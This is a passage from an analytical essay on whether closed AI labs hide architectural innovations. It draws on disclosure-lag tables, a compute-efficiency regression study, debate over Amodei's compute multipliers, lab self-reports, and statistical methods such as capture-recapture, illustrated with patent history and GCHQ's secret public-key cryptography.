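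Open developers have continued to change the transformer. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model in which a small, low-compute component scans the earlier text and selects 2,048 tokens for the main attention mechanism to use. That is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. Zhipu AI adopted the method in GLM-5 in February 2026. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a memory of fixed size. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* rates it as much faster than its competitors but not among the best performers.

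Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, contrasts these designs with the early Llama models, which were a simple stack of repeated blocks. Current models mix compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention. Developers have also extended routing from the feedforward layers to attention blocks and the shortcuts between layers. The simplest stagnation claim is therefore hard to defend, even if one ignores all the closed labs' work. One can still argue that these changes matter less than earlier ones, since many of them reduce the computation needed to process long texts without making the model much more capable.

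### How long features stayed hidden

In the table of disclosure lags, "first known use" means the earliest date supported by public evidence, usually the model's launch. Labs train models for months before launch, so a lag of "none" only means that the company disclosed the feature by the time customers could use the model. The last three rows are the comparison group.

| Feature | Model | First known use | Disclosure | Lag | Earlier public precedent |
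|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating local and full attention | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | May 2020 | None | Sparse Transformer, 2019 |
| Mixture of experts | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, if the leak is right | June 2023, by leak only | 10 months | GShard, 2020 |
| Learned attention sinks | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Unknown | August 2025 | Unknown | Off-by-one attention, 2023 |
| 4-bit expert weights | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Unknown | August 2025 | Unknown | MXFP4 standard, 2023 |
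| Mixture of experts | Gemini 1.5 (Google) | February 2024 | February 2024, without details | None | GShard, 2020 |
| Five local layers per full layer | Gemma 3 (Google) | Unknown | March 2025 | Unknown | Character.AI, June 2024 |
| Per-layer embeddings | Gemma 3n (Google) | Unknown | May 2025 | Unknown | Related speedrun trick, December 2024 |
| Mixture of experts | Grok-1 (xAI) | October 2023 | March 2024 | 5 months | GShard, 2020 |
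| Always-active expert | Grok 2 (xAI) | 2024 | August 2025 | 8 months or more | 2022 paper |
| Memory shared between layers | Character.AI's models | Unknown | June 2024 | Unknown | MIT paper, May 2024 |
| Compressed input to experts | MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | June 2026 | None | Nvidia, 2025 |
| Four of 128 experts, plus a shared one | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | October 2026 | 23 days at most | DeepSeek, 2024 |
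| 4-bit weights | Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | December 2026 | None | gpt-oss, 2025 |
| Compressed attention memory | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | May 2024 | None | None known |
| Many small experts | DeepSeek's January 2024 model | January 2024 | January 2024 | None | Larger experts, 2020 |
| Balancing by bias | DeepSeek-V3 | August 2024, in tests | August 2024 | None | Other methods without a penalty, 2021 |

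The known lags are all well under two years, but they aren't a fair sample. A lag can be measured only after the feature is disclosed and someone can date its first use, so a feature that a lab has hidden since 2022 would be missing from the table. The five cases with unknown dates also include the two where a company is most likely to have had an idea before the public did: memory sharing at Character.AI and per-layer embeddings at Google.

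### Recombination or selective release?

One reading of this evidence is that closed labs have hidden few inventions, because they mostly recombine public ideas. Nearly every feature has a precedent, and the clearest new mechanisms came from DeepSeek, which published them immediately. The closed labs did conceal which public ideas they had adopted and how well those ideas worked together.

The precedents are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a researcher who writes a technical report will cite the closest published paper for each feature, even if the lab found the idea first. If Character.AI had waited a year to describe its system, the MIT paper would have looked like the obvious source for its memory sharing.

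On the other reading, labs leave their best designs out of what they release, so the disclosures give only a lower bound on what they have invented. Suppose a third of the architectural features in closed flagships were unpublished inventions. If ten disclosed features were a random sample, the chance that none would be an unpublished invention is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, so finding none would be strong evidence against hidden invention. If labs always hold their inventions back, the chance is 100%, and finding none would be no evidence at all.

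How companies select what to release therefore matters more than how many features have precedents. Gemma and gpt-oss are the most heavily filtered sources, and Gemma's lack of mixture-of-experts layers shows that a release can leave out something important. The Grok weights, Character.AI's account and Microsoft's report are better evidence because they concern systems the companies built for their own products. They also show mostly familiar parts, which makes the first reading fairly convincing for xAI up to 2024 and for Microsoft in 2026.

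The evidence from released weights and technical reports is less convincing for the labs with the strongest models. xAI released Grok 2's weights only after replacing the model, and Microsoft compares MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65% of the tasks in an internal coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. These companies may have less to hide than the leaders and more to gain from attracting developers and researchers.

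Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Models with public architectures have therefore reached the same scores within months, despite whatever the leading labs are hiding. But a benchmark score doesn't show how much compute a model needed, so a closed lab could have a much more efficient design and still appear only three months ahead.

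OpenAI's and Google's disclosures still give only a lower bound on how much the architecture of their current flagship models has changed. Anthropic has never released a Claude model's weights or described its architecture in detail, so there is no comparable lower bound for Claude.

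## Do closed labs get more capability from the same compute?

If closed labs have better architectures than the public knows about, their models should score higher than other models trained with the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for such an advantage in 809 models. Its figures suggest that OpenAI got about ten times as much from its compute as a typical small developer, but the data are also compatible with no advantage, or with one of several hundredfold. People inside the labs know much more, but they rarely separate architecture from everything else that improves a model.

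### Comparing models at equal compute

Mertens and colleagues at MIT studied models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from Hugging Face's leaderboard for open-weight models, and the researchers added closed models from other sources. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and adjusted the scores so random guessing earns zero. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

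They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual,

where y is a model's score and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1 for a score of 73%. The period effect captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer effect captures a company's constant advantage. The residual is whatever remains peculiar to one model. Ten large developers each have their own effect. The baseline is a group of small developers, many of them non-profits.

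The estimate of β was 0.789, so a model that scores 50% should score about 69% with ten times the compute. This makes it possible to express any other effect as a compute factor. If a developer's effect is ν, its models score as if they had M times as much compute, where

M = 10^(ν/β).

The same formula can be applied to periods. The effect for July 2024 to March 2025, relative to October 2022 to September 2023, was 0.692, so matching a late model's score in the early period would have taken 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times the compute. The effect for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, was already 0.702. Taken literally, these estimates imply that shared progress stopped in 2024, but the standard errors (0.182 and 0.128) are large enough that substantial progress could have continued. The estimates would also level off if labs kept inventing but stopped sharing.

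The table applies the formula to the ten developers. The rough 95% range takes each effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and holds β at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61× | 41× to 92× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61× | 37× to 99× |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23× | 9× to 57× |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13× | 0.2× to 950× |
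| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9× | 0.2× to 390× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7× | 2× to 22× |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5× | 1× to 23× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2× | 0.6× to 8× |

To reach the same score as a small developer, OpenAI might have needed anywhere from 1/550 as much compute to five times as much. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are also too wide to be useful. We therefore can't tell from these data whether these labs have a large hidden advantage.

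The ranges are so wide because these labs' models are nearly all very large, while the baseline developers' models are mostly small. The estimate of OpenAI's effect therefore depends on extrapolating the effect of compute across a huge gap. Suppose OpenAI's models used 10,000 times as much compute as the baseline models. If the true value of β were 0.689 instead of 0.789, the regression would have attributed 0.4 log-odds too much to compute. OpenAI's effect would then be about 1.2, and its compute factor would be 56 instead of 10. The table holds β fixed, which probably makes its ranges too narrow.

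The choice of baseline also makes the closed labs look better. OpenAI's estimated advantage is smaller against large developers that publish their architectures: 2.2× over Meta, 4.6× over DeepSeek and 1.5× over Alibaba. The highest factors in the table belong to Nvidia, Microsoft and 01.AI, which all released their models' weights.

Nvidia's factor illustrates how a developer effect can include the benefit of compute used to train an earlier model. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any of the ten developers had used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. By the study's own formula, training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is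 nearly 300 times the compute counted for Minitron and more than Google used for Flan-UL2. Running Minitron does save money, but its low training figure isn't evidence that its architecture learns more from a given amount of compute.

### Why compute seems to explain the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3. The residuals subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than Llama 2 70B relative to what each model's compute and developer would predict.

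Secret methods could be valuable even though this result makes their contribution look small. According to the study's figures, compute grew by a factor of about 5,000 between the two models, or 3.7 powers of ten, which added 2.9 to the log-odds. A secret method equivalent to 10× more compute is only one power of ten, so it would add 0.8. But a lab that had it could match a rival's model with a tenth of the compute, which at the frontier might save hundreds of millions of dollars.

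The figure of 2.9 also depends on using one value of β for all 809 models. For the 61 larger models from major developers, β falls to 0.467. At that value, a 5,000-fold increase in compute contributes 1.7, about two-thirds of the improvement. In this subset, OpenAI's effect exceeds Meta's by 0.698 and DeepSeek's by 0.292, equivalent to about 31 and 4 times as much compute, respectively. This is the study's strongest hint of a closed-lab advantage, but the sample is small and the compute figures for its closed models are guesses.

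The regression could miss part of the gain from a scale-dependent innovation such as the transformer. In its equation, a better method multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs, so any extra gain in large runs would tend to be attributed to compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether β had changed over time. Their estimate rose by a quarter, from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last, but the change was not significant because its standard error was larger than the change itself. A real change of that size would matter a great deal at the frontier.

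Another problem is that the developer effect is constant over the two and a half years, so the gain from an invention that OpenAI adopted halfway through would partly end up in the residuals. Even after adjusting for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues list company-specific innovations that change over time as one possible cause, along with fine-tuning and specialisation. Across the full sample, the residuals accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, compute for 32% and the developer for about 14%.

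### Guessed compute and miscounted experts

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter and token counts that the formula needs. For 16 models, the researchers took them from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes outside estimates, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. Any error in the estimates directly affects the results. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of compute to the frontier improvement falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the estimated efficiency of GPT-4.5 becomes ten times as high.

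The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the other 793 models and again found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. We can learn little about closed labs from this check, because dropping the guesses drops most of their large models. In this smaller sample, the best model in the last period is the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%. Compute contributes 1.5, shared progress 0.7, the developer −0.3 and the residual −0.7. These add up to 1.2, but the published total is 2.5 and the two models' scores imply 1.8, so there is an error in the arithmetic.

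There may be a more serious error in the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, which is 10^25.8 operations. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying that by six and by all 671 billion parameters gives almost exactly the study's figure. But each token passes through only 37 billion of the parameters, so the real total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 18 times less. With the lower figure, compute grew only fourfold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3. At the study's value of β, that would explain about a quarter of the improvement in score, instead of four-fifths. (Correcting every such model would change β as well, so this is only a rough indication.)

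Counting parameters this way makes any mixture-of-experts model look wasteful and hides the gain from what is probably the most important architectural change at the frontier since GPT-3. If the researchers counted GPT-4's parameters the same way and used the leaked figures, they overstated its training compute more than sixfold and understated OpenAI's efficiency by the same factor.

The study also leaves out ten reasoning models that would otherwise have qualified, including OpenAI's o1, because their developers don't disclose how much compute the models use while answering. Adding them made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they cover none of the models that the leading labs sell now.

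Even a precise estimate of the developer effect wouldn't measure architecture. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a company's "secret sauce" might consist of fine-tuning methods, high-quality data, larger models to learn from or excellent engineering. On a mathematics test, where developers can gain a lot by training on suitable problems, the estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models rose from 41× to 186×. For more recent evidence on later training, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base networks predicted text equally well. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. Much of the difference between two labs' benchmark scores could therefore arise after the stage where a better architecture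 would help most.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Lab leaders know how much compute their companies use. In a January 2025 essay, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes at length, Dario Amodei wrote that every frontier AI company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", and guessed that these multipliers together now improved efficiency by about 4× a year. If the gains multiply, about eight discoveries of 1.2× or two of 2× each year would produce that rate.

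Amodei contrasted this with a rate of 1.68× a year from a 2020 paper by a team at OpenAI, where Amodei then worked. The team found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition network had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Amodei thought progress had sped up since, and added that the older figure left out "efficiency and hardware". The 4× may therefore include such savings. Amodei's examples of a multiplier are a change to the transformer and a way of running a model more efficiently on the same chips, and the essay has no separate rate for architecture.

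Steven Byrnes found the number implausible. At 4× a year, seven years of work on transformers would have made them 16,000 times as efficient, but his own tally of public improvements came to less than 10×. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, if a company doubles its number of chips, communication between them can become a bottleneck, so that training uses 40% of their peak speed instead of 60%. Engineers who then bring it back to 60% might well record a multiplier of 1.5×. Anyone who multiplies that by the doubling of chips will conclude that the company has three times as much effective compute, when it has only twice as much. Gains from new chips can also be counted twice. Adapting training to a chip that can calculate with shorter numbers takes real work, but an outsider will already have counted the gain as better hardware.

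Data from published training runs support part of this argument. A commenter on the essay collected figures for the share of their chips' peak speed that developers achieved. It was 30% for a run by Nvidia in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, with a high of 55% in between. Despite six years of hard engineering work, the share rose by less than a factor of two, mostly because larger clusters are harder to keep busy. If many multipliers raise only this share, a lab can find one every month without reducing the number of operations its next model needs.

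Other commenters thought Byrnes had misread Amodei, who gave 4× as the yearly rate "today", not for all of the previous seven years. Byrnes reworded the passage but argued that the total must still be at least 3,000×, since three 10× discoveries alone would make 1,000×, before counting smaller ones. That minimum is too high, because the total would be about 800× if the yearly rate had climbed steadily from 1.68× in 2018 to 4× in 2025. Byrnes would also be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. Commenters replied that labs now employ far more researchers and that AI itself may help them.

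They also disagreed about whether a multiplier includes better training data. One commenter had assumed it does, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording points to architecture and hardware use. The difference is large in Byrnes's example of nanochat, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from four factors: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year, and data accounts for the largest share.

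Amodei's 4× is most likely an honest estimate of a broad quantity, of which new architecture is only a part. He has seen a frontier lab's internal results and probably knows better than any outsider how often such discoveries occur. But he gave the estimate in an essay about DeepSeek, in which he argued that its cheap training run was an expected point on an existing trend and that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China. A high estimate of normal progress supports the first claim. Byrnes is an outsider with no company to promote, but a low estimate fits his existing theory that researchers soon get close to the best possible efficiency with any given approach.

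### What the labs measure about themselves

OpenAI has since published two reports on the pace of its own research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how much its researchers use coding agents, how many experiments they run and how often the agents succeed. Experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI cautions that it also had much more compute than in 2025. The company expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because whatever AI can't do becomes the bottleneck. High-level planning, the work closest to deciding which new designs to try, made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced.

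The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, numbers of experiments and an index of model capability. None of these isolates the effect of architecture, though the capability index comes closest. It would also rise if OpenAI had used more compute, better data or longer fine-tuning.

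The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March, although researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 75% failure rate for complex code that runs finished models.

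The interviews in the November report are more relevant to hidden invention than the statistics are. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the stage at which a network first learns from large amounts of text. So OpenAI's researchers believe they made important discoveries in 2026 about the stage where architecture matters most, though these could equally concern data or training settings. The staff are well placed to know, but OpenAI chose what to publish and wants to show that it is on course for its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

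Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist published something closer to a direct measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026): the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which is their error in predicting text before any fine-tuning. Pachocki acknowledges that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but argues that the need for shared safety standards matters more. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample from OpenAI's codebase. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

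OpenAI's curve plots loss against date, not compute, so its flat early part may not mean that the lab's methods stagnated. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If OpenAI trained the base of GPT-5.2 with a fifth of the compute it used for GPT-4, that similar loss would mean a fivefold gain in efficiency. The steep fall in 2026 could come from better methods or simply from larger training runs. OpenAI's test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

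Anthropic responded by sharing its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that labs rarely release such data. We still can't use the two curves to tell which company gets more from its compute. Mowshowitz points out that loss depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text it tests on, so figures from different labs aren't directly comparable.

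The best evidence on efficiency inside a closed lab comes from a review that Anthropic allowed the evaluation group METR to conduct, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Over 11 weeks, a METR team reviewed the company's training compute, staffing and internal test results, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

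Anthropic therefore seems to have found ways to get more capability from its compute, and faster than before. These methods may have little to do with architecture, since better data and fine-tuning would have the same effect on test scores. The evaluators compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, so their estimate doesn't show that it is ahead of labs that publish their designs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the question further. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it believed its rivals didn't already know everything useful.

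## How can an analyst correct for work that has not been disclosed?

Analysts who can't see a lab's internal records can still correct the public ones. They can scale up recent counts of innovations to allow for late disclosure, work out how large an efficiency gain hidden methods could explain, or use the overlap between closed and open labs' discoveries to estimate how many ideas are missing from the public record. Each correction needs an assumption about how labs behave, and secrecy makes that assumption hard to check. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative.

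### Allowing for late disclosure

Recent years look less inventive partly because the public hasn't yet heard about everything labs did in them. To correct for this, an analyst dates each known innovation by when a lab first used it, not by when the public found out. If the leaks about GPT-4 are right, its mixture of experts belongs to 2022, although outsiders heard of it in 2023. The analyst then divides each year's count by the share of innovations that labs normally disclose by that age:

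estimated total = known innovations / share normally disclosed by that age.

The analyst has to estimate the shares from an older period. Suppose outsiders now know of 20 innovations that labs first used in some earlier year. Four were public by the end of the following year, nine in total by the end of the second year and twelve by the end of the third, which gives shares of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.6. At the end of 2026, the analyst knows of six innovations from 2023, five from 2024 and two from 2025.

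| First used | Known | Share normally disclosed | Estimated total | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 to 17 |
| 2024 | 5 | 0.45 | 11 | 6 to 22 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 to 33 |

The known counts fall by two-thirds, but the corrected totals are flat, so the slowdown vanishes.

The last column gives the range of totals consistent with the known count at the 95% level, assuming every innovation had the same independent chance of disclosure. The range for 2025 is very wide because it is based on only two disclosed innovations. A third would raise the estimate from 10 to 15. The correction can therefore show that an apparent slowdown is weak evidence of a real one, but it can't show that invention held steady.

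Economists face a similar problem with patents, because recent inventions are missing from the data until the patent office grants their patents. *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2017) found that these gaps bias estimates of trends over time and comparisons between technologies and regions. When researchers add up patents by company, the errors remain after popular adjustments.

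A single set of shares may also be wrong for some kinds of innovation. *Time in Purgatory*, a study of how long American patent applications take to examine, found that the type of technology mattered most and that the inventor's characteristics had only small effects. Language-model innovations probably also differ by type, since released weights reveal much more about architecture than about tuning. An analyst with enough data should therefore estimate separate shares for architecture and for training methods.

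*The NBER Patent Citation Data File* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2001) discusses a related problem with counts of the citations patents receive, and describes two remedies. The first is to divide each patent's citations by the average for its group. This wouldn't test for stagnation, because dividing each year's figures by that year's average would remove a real slowdown along with a false one. The second is to estimate the separate influences on citation rates statistically, which would take far more data than a few dozen known innovations.

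A more serious problem is that labs may never disclose some innovations at all. The share that the public knows about by age a is

F(a) = p × G(a),

where p is the share that labs ever disclose, and G(a) is the part of that share that has come out by age a. Past disclosures can tell an analyst about G but not about p, because the 20 innovations from the earlier year include only those that came out. If labs kept another 20 from that year secret for good, the true shares would be 0.1, 0.225 and 0.3, half of what the analyst thinks. The same known counts of 6, 5 and 2 therefore fit very different histories.

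| What labs really do | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything eventually, with the usual delays | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Keep half of each year's innovations secret for good | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Keep none of 2023's secret for good, a quarter of 2024's and half of 2025's | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Disclose faster than before, so that 60% of 2024's and 50% of 2025's are already public | 10 | 8 | 4 |

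As with plain counts, the trend is accurate only if the share of work that is never disclosed stays constant. If that share has grown, invention may have doubled while the analyst sees no change. If labs now disclose faster, invention really has slowed. Known disclosure lags can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they come only from disclosed features.

Growing permanent secrecy is the most likely of these for the leading closed labs, given that they have published much less since 2022. At Google DeepMind, for example, an analyst could allow for the reported six-month embargo, which changes only G. But vetting that permanently blocks a paper lowers p, and an analyst could not detect this from later publications.

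### Finding a record that doesn't depend on disclosure

To learn what share of innovations labs disclose, an analyst needs a second record that includes the undisclosed ones. Moser (2012), in *Innovation without Patents*, found such a record in the catalogues of world's fairs, which listed exhibits whether or not their inventors had patented them. Moser used the catalogues to study more than 8,000 British and American innovations from 1851 to 1915. In 1851, 89% of the British exhibits had no patent, so someone who relied on patents would have seen only about one in nine.

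The catalogues also cover countries that had no patents to count. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, Moser compared exhibits from countries with and without patent laws and found no evidence that the laws raised the level of innovation.

A historian cannot reliably get the true number of inventions by dividing a patent count by 11%. Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, found that patenting depended above all on the industry, and argued that a key reason may be how easily inventors could keep their work secret. Suppose that two industries each produce 100 inventions, and that inventors patent 20 of them in the first industry but only 2 in the second, where secrecy is easier. The overall share is 11%, but dividing each industry's patent count by it gives 182 inventions for the first and 18 for the second. If inventors then moved from the first industry to the second,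 the total patent count would fall even if they invented as much as before.

Innovation in language models could appear to slow if researchers moved from architecture to training methods, which are harder to see from outside. The undisclosed innovations may also be unusually valuable, because labs have the most reason to hide their largest advances. In patent records, by contrast, the missing inventions were often the lesser ones, since Moser found that high-quality exhibits were more likely to be patented.

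No such catalogue exists for closed models. Customers can see what a closed model does but not how it was built. The closest substitute is a model that a company built for its own products and later released, such as xAI's Grok-1. With enough of these models, an analyst could check what share of their features outsiders knew about before the release. But few have been released, and none is a recent flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic.

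### Bounding the hidden gain

An analyst can also skip the counting and calculate how much extra efficiency hidden work could account for. The analyst divides the yearly efficiency gain of whole models by the gain from known causes. Suppose that whole models improve by 3× a year and that known innovations account for 1.3×. Since 3 / 1.3 is about 2.3, at most 2.3× a year is unexplained.

Better training data probably accounts for a good part of this. If data contributes 1.5× to 2× a year, the remainder is between about 1.54× and 1.15× a year. (Patel and Han's twelvefold gain from data over six years is about 1.5× a year.) Over three years, 1.15× a year compounds to about 1.5×, while 1.54× compounds to 3.6×.

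Before attributing the remainder to undisclosed architecture, the analyst must also remove the effects of post-training, compute that was overlooked (as can happen with distillation), published methods missing from the list, and older inventions whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer.

If better post-training alone is worth 1.2× a year, the remainder falls from 1.54× to 1.28× at the top of the range and from 1.15× to 0.96× at the bottom. A figure below 1 would mean that the known causes explain more than the whole gain, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

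The remaining gain still includes the effects of secret optimisers, training settings and architecture. If architecture accounted for half of a 1.54× yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, it would contribute only 1.24× a year.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement for whole models. The table shows the result at the bottom of Anson Ho's range (2×), at the 3× used above and at Ho's best guess (10×). The gain from known innovations stays at 1.3× throughout.

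| Whole-model gain per year | Unexplained before removing data | After removing 1.5× for data | After removing 2× for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 0.77× |
| 3× | 2.3× | 1.5× | 1.15× |
| 10× | 7.7× | 5.1× | 3.8× |

At 2× a year there is almost no room for hidden innovation, but at 10× hidden work could be far more important than everything on the public list. Reporting a single bound without this range gives a false impression of precision.

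The bound can also be too low. If the gains from known innovations overlap and are together worth 1.15× instead of 1.3×, the unexplained part is 2.6×, not 2.3×. The whole-model rate, which should come from closed models, could also be an underestimate.

Even a tight bound would not rule out architectural advances that efficiency figures don't measure, such as a form of attention that makes it practical to process very long texts.

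### Estimating from rediscoveries

The more often closed and open labs independently find the same ideas, the fewer ideas both have probably missed. Biologists use this reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

The analyst starts with a list of ideas that closed labs found, pieced together from leaks, released weights and later reports. The next step is to list the ideas that open labs found in the same period and count how many are on both lists. Suppose there are 12 ideas on the closed list, 20 on the open list and 8 on both. Closed labs then found 8 of the 20 open ideas, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the ideas within reach at the time, their 12 ideas are 40% of the total, which is

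12 × 20 / 8 = 30.

The two lists contain 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 different ideas, so the public knows of 24 out of an estimated 30. Closed labs may have found some of the other six and kept quiet, or nobody may have found them yet. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. An overlap of seven would give a total of 34, and an overlap of nine would give 27.

The method works only if a discovery on one side doesn't make the same discovery more likely on the other. But researchers change jobs and read each other's papers. Suppose closed labs got four of the eight shared ideas from new recruits or published work. In that case, they found only eight ideas independently, four of which are on the open list. The estimated total becomes 8 × 20 / 4 = 40, so 16 ideas are missing instead of 6. An analyst who counts borrowed ideas as rediscoveries will overestimate how complete the public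 record is.

Easy ideas have the same effect, even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose there are 60 ideas to find, 10 easy and 50 hard. Open labs find all 10 easy ideas and a fifth of the hard ones, or 20 in total. Closed labs find 7 easy ideas and a tenth of the hard ones, or 12 in total. If they search independently, both will have found those 7 easy ideas but only about one of the hard ones, or about 8 in total. The analyst sees the same 12, 20 and 8 as before, and estimates that there are 30 ideas when there are 60.

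The estimate can also be too high. Closed labs might concentrate on designs that help only in very large training runs, while open labs look for ways to save money on small ones. The overlap would then be small because the two groups were working on different problems, not because many ideas remained to be found. For language models, staff moves and easy ideas, which increase the overlap, seem more important because the architectures that labs have disclosed are so alike. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low.

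### Rediscovery at GCHQ

Cryptography offers an example of secret and open researchers working on the same problem. Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved in 1970 that this was possible in principle. Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that Clifford Cocks wrote up a workable method in November 1973, essentially what is now known as RSA. Malcolm Williamson later devised a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, and described it in an internal paper in August 1976.

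American academics soon found the same methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the key exchange in November 1976, and three researchers at MIT described RSA in April 1977. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, GCHQ did not officially disclose its own work until 1997.

The academics also found things that GCHQ had missed. Ellis concedes that nobody there had anticipated a family of schemes based on the "knapsack problem", although these turned out to be weak. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, adds that the British didn't think of digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message.

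GCHQ may have had other inventions to hide. Ellis warns readers that the account will mention only techniques that are already public, so everything on the secret list was bound to be on the open one too. In the illustrative example, a closed list of eight ideas that all appear on the open list would give 8 × 20 / 8 = 20, the length of the open list, however many other ideas the labs were hiding. Analysts run the same risk when they build a closed list from features that AI companies have chosen to reveal.

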